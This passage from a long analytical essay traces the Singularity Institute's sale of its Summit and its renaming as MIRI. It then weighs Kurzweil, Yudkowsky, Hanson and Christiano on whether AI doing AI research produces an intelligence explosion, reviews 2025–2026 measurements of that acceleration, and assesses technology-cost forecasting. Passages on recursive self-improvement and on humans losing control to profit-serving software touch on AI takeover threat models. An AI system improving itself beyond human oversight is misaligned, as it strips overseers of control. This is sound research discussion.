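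The University, which is not accredited, opened in 2009 at NASA's research park with a ten-week summer course and shorter programmes for executives. It teaches people to use fast-improving technologies on large problems such as energy and health, an approach that follows from Kurzweil's belief that such technologies improve at a predictable rate. Fox thought it had little to do with the Singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense, because it dealt with the next generation of gadgets rather than the transformation Kurzweil expected in the 2040s. According to Fox, Yudkowsky called this "technoyay".

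A commenter disagreed, arguing that an organisation that helps people ride a wave of accelerating change is working on the Singularity as Kurzweil defines it. Fox replied that Kurzweil talks a lot about the point at which change becomes blindingly fast, while the University concentrates on the slower stage before it. But he accepted that "Singularity" could now mean accelerating change in general.

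The names Singularity Institute and Singularity University were easy to mix up, and Kurzweil had links to both organisations. Fox had heard graduates of the University say they had been "at Singularity" the week before, as one might say "at Harvard". One of the Institute's supporters complained that almost every journalist he spoke to confused the two.

The word "singularity" had caused the Institute trouble before the University existed. In the comments under the Fight Aging! post of 2006, a reader told the Institute that it seemed far too confident of a good outcome. Someone replied that its members were horribly afraid of a disaster. The reader then quoted the Institute's website, which gave its mission as to "accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". A person writing for the Institute answered that parts of the site were four or five years out of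 date, and suggested that its purpose might be clearer if the reader replaced "singularity" with "Friendly AI". The Institute had caused some of the confusion itself, because it had changed its mind about the danger in the early 2000s but left the older, more enthusiastic text online.

### The sale of the Summit

In August 2011 the Institute adopted a strategic plan with four main priorities: research first, then outreach and fundraising, then a better-run organisation, and finally the annual Summit. Late that year, Singularity University approached the Institute about buying the conference. At about the same time, Vassar left for a medical research company and Muehlhauser took over as the Institute's leader.

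The talks lasted a year. Meanwhile the Institute organised one more Summit, on 13 and 14 October 2012 at the Nob Hill Masonic Auditorium in San Francisco. The University announced the purchase on 6 December 2012, on these terms:

- The University acquired the Summit.
- It also acquired the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org.
- The Institute would continue its work under a new name.
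- The Institute would remain a co-producer of the Summit "in some succeeding years".

The University planned to expand the conference and organise it around its own courses, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and entrepreneurship. Its chief executive, Rob Nail, said that the University was also proud to support serious research on the implications of AI, and that the Institute was well respected for this work.

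Neither side announced the price. Muehlhauser called it a "sizable chunk of funding" and compared the deal to the successful sale of a start-up. The Institute put most of the money into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, not into daily operations. The University paid over time, and MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) reported on 1 July 2015 that the payments had recently ended.

The Institute's accounts give a rough indication of the price. In 2014 the Institute began to record income when it was owed rather than when it arrived. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of figures from that year's tax return, shows an adjustment of $663,840 for the change. Such an adjustment mainly reflects money already owed to the Institute, minus its own unpaid bills. The University was still paying for the Summit at the time, so its remaining payments may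 account for much of the sum. The return also shows that the Institute was owed $307,971 at the end of 2014, which would fit a series of payments that ended the following year. But the return does not link either figure to the Summit, and the full price would also include payments made before 2014. The price may have been in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, but this is a guess.

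Subtracting donations from total revenue does not give the price either. The Institute's 2013 revenue was $1,722,383, and the gifts Muehlhauser listed come to about $1,659,000, but he counted from March to March, while the tax return covers the calendar year. His total also includes $525,000 in a volatile cryptocurrency and $89,000 of goods or services.

### The new name and the turn to research

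At the end of January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI explained in its announcement that it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It had also done some market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They advised a general name, since an organisation's activities may change. MIRI's mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

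Fox liked the new name because it dropped two awkward terms. "Singularity" revealed too much about the Institute's beliefs, and software companies had shunned "artificial intelligence" since the field lost funding and prestige around 1990. But he thought "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" could describe any group that builds AI. The name did not show that the Institute was worried about AI.

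By then the turn to technical research had begun. From 11 November 2012, almost a month before the sale became public, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász spent a week on mathematics at the Institute's office in Berkeley. They worked on a problem that matters for a self-improving AI, which has to reason about its own reasoning. In ordinary logic, a language that can describe the truth of its own sentences runs into paradoxes, such as "this sentence is false". The group found that it could avoid many of these paradoxes by giving sentences probabilities. MIRI's *March Newsletter* describes the result as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for a system that reasons about itself. The group did not yet know whether the same approach would get around Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can trust its own proofs.

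A second workshop, in April 2013, lasted three weeks. By April 2014, MIRI had three full-time researchers on Friendly AI and no plans for another ticketed conference. Its spending had fallen 47 per cent, from $1,314,099 in 2012 to $702,093 in 2013, mostly because it no longer ran the Summit or paid for rationality training, which had moved to a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later became one of MIRI's largest donors, also understood that MIRI made technical research its main focus in 2013, after several years of explaining the problem of AI safety to the public and to influential people.

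The change also contributed to two departures. Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, had moved to Michigan and left because there was no longer a Summit to run. Anissimov, the media director, left in January 2013. MIRI attributed his departure to the sale and to major changes in its public communications.

### Why the camps parted

Fox's account gives some support to the idea that the two camps separated because they disagreed about what was coming. He thought the Summit was "always off-topic" for the Institute and closer to what the University did. The counts above suggest that this was true mainly from 2008 onwards. One commenter was delighted that the Institute had given up the conference, because he found it bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the Institute. He thought he would now probably donate more.

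But the timing does not fit a break over doctrine. Yudkowsky had set out the disagreement in 2007, and the Institute continued to invite Kurzweil for another five years, including to the last Summit before the sale. It also agreed to keep producing the conference with Kurzweil's University. The Institute had not turned against the word "Singularity" either, as it had bought the address singularity.org only shortly before giving it up. Less than three months before the sale, Muehlhauser ended his letter in MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) by thanking supporters for helping it to "work toward a positive Singularity".

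When the sale was announced, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that the Institute would change its name to prevent confusion between the two organisations. There is no good reason to doubt this official explanation. The University had a strong interest in clear ownership of the word. It was preparing to become a for-profit company, and a month earlier it had acquired the news website Singularity Hub.

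But the confusion does not explain why the Institute gave up its conference as well as its name, since renaming one organisation would have been enough to end the mix-up. Nor does it explain why the older organisation, which had used the word first, gave way. Fox said the reason was money, and joked that the parties had followed the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that when people can bargain easily, a right tends to go to whoever values it most. The word was worth more to a school that sold courses under it than to a small institute that wanted to hire mathematicians.

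A change of priorities explains the sale better. The Summit was already fourth on the Institute's list before the University made contact. In the newsletter announcing the sale, Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years mainly on building a movement. He now considered this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", since there were enough supporters to provide suitable researchers, if the Institute could afford to hire them. The best evidence is that in 2012, the same year as the sale, the Institute also turned its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. That training had nothing to do with Kurzweil, nobody confused it with Singularity University, and no rival school had a claim to it.

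It is still not certain whether the new priorities or the offer came first. The top research item in the 2011 plan was "public-facing" work on how to bring about a positive Singularity. The mathematics workshops began a year later, when the talks with the University were well advanced. The prospect of a large payment may have made an expensive research team seem realistic. Muehlhauser presented the sale as a way to pay for the research.

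Fox's claim that there were "no Singularity Wars" fits all of this, but he was not a neutral witness. He belonged to the Institute, was writing after a deal he admired, and based his claim on having heard no squabbling. The official statements are no more independent, because the two organisations had just completed a sale and had every reason to compliment each other. But a serious quarrel would probably have left some trace in the comments under Fox's post. Former outsiders and people with inside knowledge corrected him there on small points, such as who had owned a web address, but none of them described a fight.

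The doctrinal difference still mattered. If the Institute had agreed with Kurzweil that steady progress would lead humans to merge with machines, it would have lost little by being mistaken for his University, and a conference on exciting new technology would have been part of its work. But it expected a danger that most speakers never mentioned, so it could sell the Summit without giving up anything it thought essential.

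## Does progress stay on its curve once machines do the research?

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected machines to take over the work of improving machines. Kurzweil thought progress would then stay on its existing curve, while Yudkowsky thought it would stop following it. When the Institute sold the Summit, nobody could test either view, because people still did almost all the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and since 2025 several groups have tried to measure the effect.

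### The growth equation

Let I be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that capability alone determines how fast it grows:

dI/dt = I^p

This is the equation for knowledge that Sandberg discussed, with g set to 1 and p in place of φ. The accelerating-change school expects roughly p = 1, and a value above 1 gives the extreme version of an intelligence explosion. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. With I starting at 1, the three cases look like this:

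| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

After 0.25 units of time, the highest and lowest values differ by about 3 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide, so early data are poor evidence of which view is right. After 1.9 units they differ by a factor of about a hundred, and the last curve reaches infinity at 2 units.

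Doubling times are more informative. With p = 1.5, the first three doublings take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29 units of time, each about 71 per cent as long as the one before. With p = 1, they all take 0.69. But even a good estimate of p from the past may not apply to the future. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky could have agreed on the value of p while people do the research and still disagreed about its value once machines do it.

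A rising growth rate would not settle the dispute either, because the growth rate also rises in Kurzweil's double exponential. No value of p produces that curve, but Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a test for any function f(I) in place of I^p. The time growth takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(I) from the starting level upwards. The integral is 2 for I^1.5, as in the table, but infinite for I log I, which gives a double exponential. So an acceleration in AI progress could favour either man, depending on how it continued. The chain-reaction version of Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the length of each cycle of improvement, which the equation leaves out.

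### Hanson against a sudden local explosion

The economist Robin Hanson accepted neither Kurzweil's smooth curve nor Yudkowsky's explosion. He debated Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" was their word for a very rapid self-improvement.)

Hanson based his expectations on economic history. His June 2008 article "Economics of the Singularity" divided the past into eras of steady growth separated by abrupt jumps. The human economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under hunting, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of similar proportions would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. In terms of the equation, p is 1 within each era, but the growth rate jumps when a new era begins. Hanson therefore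 expected a break at least as dramatic as anything in Kurzweil, but he expected it to speed up growth across the whole economy.

Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. That is a single curve with p = 2, whereas Hanson saw several exponentials. The long-run data are too coarse to distinguish between the two, so they provide little evidence about the next jump.

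Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Tools help improve other tools all the time, he wrote, but such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

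Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It seemed as likely as any small group to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. But its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

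Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He proposed adding "recursivity" to Hanson's list of things that help one competitor pull ahead. He meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input or changes its structure. An AI might rewrite the part of itself that does the engineering, whereas a better text editor leaves the engineer's brain as it was. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should build on their successes any more than human teams do.

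They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson wrote that early life seems to have eliminated every rival form, but that farming and industry spread with far less inequality between winners and losers, mainly because information leaked. He thought leaks would also limit any single AI project's lead.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in June 2011. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which covers only his side, Yudkowsky pictures a small team that makes a few discoveries, goes down to a basement and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. He guessed that this would take about ten more insights on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality. A few sentences earlier, he had guessed that the brain involves a thousand deep insights, which is hard to reconcile with ten unless most were already known. He also said that the Institute planned to keep its own most important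 insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was again the gap between chimpanzees and people. The two have nearly the same brain areas, and their lines separated only five million years ago, which left little time for new brain machinery to evolve. Yet chimpanzees play no part in the economy, and four of them together cannot do the work of one person. He inferred that a modest change in design can push a mind past a threshold, and that one project would probably cross it first. He admitted reasoning from a single example.

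Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how intelligence is structured. Hanson's view requires it to consist of many small pieces that many groups develop separately, so that no single group does enough of the work to set off a chain reaction. Yudkowsky thought the brain looked more like a few large systems working together. Neither persuaded the other, and nobody then had a machine that could test the question.

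Events since have supported Hanson more than Yudkowsky on whether a small team in a basement could build a dominant AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. They also cite an estimate that freely available models lag the best private ones by only four months. But the leading systems are general-purpose models that write code, do mathematics and run experiments, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of one powerful design than to a collection of specialised parts.

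Whether a leader could pull far ahead of its rivals is still an open question, because the value of a lead depends on the pace of progress. A four-month lead is a small advantage today. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would equal more than three years of progress at the present rate.

### Danger without a sudden break

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology writer who later spoke at the 2007 Summit, also challenged Kurzweil in The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), though he largely trusted Kurzweil's curves. He thought the predictions were about as good as anyone could make so far ahead, but too conservative about AI. He thought programs that learn for themselves might arrive one or two decades before Kurzweil expected, well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron.

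This mattered because Kurzweil relied on machines modelled on human brains, which would have human morals built in. Hall agreed that this approach was prudent, but feared that developers would take a shortcut that lacked the safeguard. Companies already used decision software that no manager understood, and it would be a short step to software that served the company's profits better than its managers did. People could thus lose control even if progress stayed on a smooth curve. Hall was right about the shortcut, since today's leading systems were built by training on data rather than by copying brains. This does not show that they lack human values, however.

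Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) gave a more exact version of the gradual view. He argued that before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. Because developers look for useful abilities at every stage, AI should affect the economy along the way. He thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading because evolution had not selected them for skill with technology. Once selection began to favour the relevant abilities, they could improve quickly.

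Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles within a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first, or something more drastic happens before either doubling. At 3 per cent growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster growth than any in living memory.

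A takeoff that is gradual in Christiano's sense is also compatible with a high value of p. Suppose successive doublings of output take eight, four, two and one years. This passes his test, but output grows sixteenfold in fifteen years, and because each doubling takes half as long as the last, growth is faster than exponential, with p = 2. Christiano rejects the sudden jump but keeps the feedback loop and most of the worry. A gradual takeoff can still be dangerous, because governments and safety researchers would have only a few years to respond to changes that used to take generations.

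By his measure, nothing has happened yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But the paper also shows how this measure could miss an acceleration. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while staying mediocre at most paid work. If those narrow abilities included something dangerous, people watching output figures would get little warning.

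### Estimates of the exponent

Economists estimate p by separating two effects. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, who partly duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above 0. Research on past software progress, including work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought, suggests that this is normal.

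If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), apart from a constant. So p equals 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Good's explosion therefore does not follow if ideas get harder to find too quickly.

Chan and colleagues used estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. The ratio of λ to β was between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three areas, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, which gives p = 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what takes a year at today's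 pace would take five weeks. The equation would reach infinity two months later, so something it omits would have to limit progress before then.

These numbers weakly support an explosion. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for the ratio includes values below 1, where progress would fade. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord describes λ as at most 1, since researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way. If the ratio is right but λ is 1, then p is about 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up takes roughly 23 months.

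A more worrying problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on larger machines, in which case the estimate of p is too high. The count of published authors could bias the estimate in either direction.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" (2025), also expected acceleration after full automation. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. That would be a serious departure from Kurzweil's trend, but it would take months, much longer than the hours or days Yudkowsky thought possible.

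All this assumes that nothing else runs short, but AI researchers need computing power to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power. If it can do so easily, the condition is the one above. If the two are poor substitutes, the condition becomes 1 − β > 1, which fails whenever ideas get harder to find, however many AI researchers there are.

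In the intermediate case, an explosion requires (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research. With the averages from Ho and Whitfill, γ would have to be below about 28 per cent. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces computing power by using changes in their relative prices, but the data were inconclusive. Even a very intelligent AI might have to wait for computing power, much as Yudkowsky had imagined it waiting for physical experiments.

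Having more AI researchers is also different from having better ones. Ord remarked that the usual model describes a "labour explosion", since it adds more workers of the same quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates greater efficiency, which lets more AI researchers run, from greater capability, which lets AI take over tasks that only people could do. In its model, the slower of the two sets the limit. An unlimited supply of AI programmers would not start an explosion if every project still had to wait for a person to choose the next experiment.

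### What public measurements can detect

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up", Epoch reported that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. A later update, with data to the start of September 2026, found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the earlier figure of 15. The index's growth therefore sped up once and then stayed fairly steady.

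Whether a straight line counts as steady or exponential growth depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so a steady gain in points becomes exponential growth in capability. On that scale, gaining 14 points in a year is a 1.2-million-fold increase, which has no everyday meaning. The same data could support p = 0 for the index and p = 1 for capability. The index can still show a change of slope, and the main one came in 2024, before coding agents did much AI research.

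METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in a more natural unit, hours of work by a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in those hours, at which it succeeds half the time. According to Chan and colleagues, time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If so, the speedup came from a new method that raises the pace only temporarily, which fits Kurzweil's chain of S-curves better than a feedback loop.

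The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for the much later GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to the older models' therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR also warns, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. This limit on the best public measure falls at about the point where AI can do substantial pieces of research.

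In another study, METR examined research directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reported that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4 per cent each. METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500, to find a further 1 per cent. It then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on an already highly optimised version. AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

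Hanson would have predicted the long run of small gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the fruit within reach, and progress then depends again on people who can climb. A burst of discoveries after each new AI model would fit this picture, and could easily look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

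### Research inside the AI companies

The companies have better evidence, though they choose how much of it to publish. Chan and colleagues, who include people at Anthropic and OpenAI, report figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

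The share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 per cent of the original time, making it only 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI does a very large share of the coding, research may speed up little if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try.

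OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code to run finished models. Researchers surveyed by OpenAI said they would give up a median of 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, each is about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but the estimate rests on a hypothetical question and doesn't show whether the gain will grow.

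Anthropic set itself a threshold closer to the point in dispute. A model reaches it by speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. It then invited METR to check, and gave it 11 weeks with internal data and staff. METR published the result in November, and the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The scores of successive models, including three that Anthropic had not released, began to climb about twice as steeply around October 2025.

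METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

This is the strongest evidence so far that machines doing research can move progress off its curve, but outsiders cannot check most of it because Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. METR's findings also concern tasks that are easy to measure, and Epoch's public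 index had shown no comparable doubling of pace by September.

Even if the finding is correct, it does not establish Yudkowsky's claim. A line that becomes twice as steep and then stays straight shows that AI made research much faster. In an explosion, the line would keep getting steeper, because each gain would speed up research further.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Part of the difficulty is that people now use the term "recursive self-improvement" almost as loosely as they used "Singularity". The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it for research that needs no human intervention. In a note on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, METR (2026) observed that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. When a company truthfully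 reports recursive self-improvement in the weakest sense, readers may therefore think it means the strongest.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided the term and asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put it at 1, because each had been roughly tripling every year.
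2. The proportional increase in research effort for each additional point on Epoch's index. This is the unknown.
3. The number of points that the index gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They estimated it at 6.5.

For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. In a survey used for comparison, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to productivity was still doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. At the threshold rate, the same 16 points would have multiplied productivity roughly tenfold.

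On this calculation the loop is real but too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, which favours Kurzweil or Hanson for now. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The margin is thin, however, and each input could move the answer:

- Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent already exceeds.
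- Research effort may be growing much faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return and raises the threshold.
- The 9 per cent is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came within the last nine points, the recent rate was about 17 per cent.
- They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. If the true gain were nearer the 1.7 implied by OpenAI's survey, the rate would be about 3 per cent.

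METR called the calibration "very loose" and said it could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee such an acceleration, because the three quantities can change. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient, and the acceleration would end there.

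A series of doubling times for software efficiency, corrected for growth in computing power and research staff, would decide the matter. If the doubling times keep getting shorter as AI does more of the work, p is above 1 and Yudkowsky was right about the feedback. If the speed-up levels off at two or three times while the models go on improving, the feedback has met a bottleneck, and Kurzweil's steady curve or Hanson's single jump describes progress better. A slowdown in the supply of chips would be an especially good test, since Kurzweil's curve depends on growing computing power and a software explosion does not.

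The companies already hold much of the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best way to measure the computing bottleneck would be to randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they suggest instead asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

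## Can technology curves date the arrival of human-level AI?

Kurzweil also used the steady curve that he expected machines to continue to set his dates, in line with his school's strong claim that such curves make fairly precise forecasts possible. But a forecaster who correctly predicts the price of computing can still be wrong about what people will build with it. Even one who predicts both correctly may not know what it takes to make a machine as capable as a person.

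### How well cost curves predict costs

The school's best evidence concerns costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected unit costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, in annual series of 10 to 39 years. They compared six rules for predicting the costs, of which two matter most here:

- Under Moore's law, in its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year.
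- Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, the cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

The researchers tested the rules by hindcasting. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Accuracy depended much less on the rule than on the technology, and some of the best forecasts were for beer, sugar and aluminium. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. The two rules usually erred in the same direction.

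The errors grow with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to predict that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

An error in the forecast price shifts the predicted date less when the price is falling faster. In the solar forecast, the price falls threefold in ten years, so a fivefold error in price shifts a date by about 15 years. If the price of computing halves every year, the same error shifts a date by just over two years. Dates for fast-improving technologies are therefore easier to predict, unless their prices are also more erratic.

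Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found a way to state such errors in advance. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which moves each year by an average step plus a random shock, and the errors for 53 technologies fell onto a single distribution. In the simplest model of this kind, a forecaster estimates the average step from m past years and forecasts τ years ahead. If K is the typical size of a shock, the variance of the error is

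K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the slope. For a twenty-year forecast, the typical error is 10K with five years of data and 4.9K with a hundred. By this formula, Kurzweil's century of data is an advantage, but the formula assumes that the average step stayed constant, and he thought it had grown.

Ray Kurzweil's curve for computing per dollar seems to have held up fairly well. In remarks collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he compared a 1939 computer with a recent Nvidia chip and put the gain in computing per dollar at 75 quadrillion-fold, or about 56 doublings. The curve he published in 2001 gives about 59 doublings between 1939 and 2024. The gain fell short of the curve by a factor of about seven, or two to three years of progress. This is a rough check, because he picked both machines and more than half of the doublings had already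 happened when he fitted the curve.

Kurzweil thought that only information technologies improve exponentially. He wrote that critics who asked why razors had not gone on to eight blades had misunderstood him, because razors are not yet an information technology. Nagy and colleagues found that beer production and offshore gas pipelines also improve exponentially, only more slowly, so exponential improvement in information technologies needs no special law. But they also cited evidence that information technologies improve faster than exponentially over long periods, which supports Kurzweil's claim of double-exponential growth.

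The near-tie between Moore's and Wright's laws matters for the dispute between the schools. The two laws give the same forecasts if production grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially, and production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Their forecasts differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. Solar production was doubling about every three years, and on the forecast above the cost would halve about every six. If production began to double every 18 months, the cost would eventually halve every three years under Wright's law but still every six under Moore's.

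The database has too few such cases to decide between the two laws. Smooth curves in the past are therefore weak evidence about what happens when the effort behind a technology suddenly increases, as Yudkowsky expected it to once machines did the research. The sample of 62 technologies may also make both laws look more accurate than they are, because the researchers took every series for which they could find data, and a technology that fails early seldom leaves ten years of production figures.

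### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

No one can tell from a price curve which products people will buy. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made hundreds of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, many of them about products. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers check the predictions for 2009. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided them into 172 statements, to be graded on a five-point scale from true to false. A companion post of the same title, on the method, reports that 18 people volunteered and nine returned assessments, each working through the statements in a random order. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, did a separate assessment.

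Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. The results, from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, appear below beside Kurzweil's own scoring of 147 predictions for 2009.

| Who judged | Predictions for | True or nearly | Undecided or partly true | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
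| Second group | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
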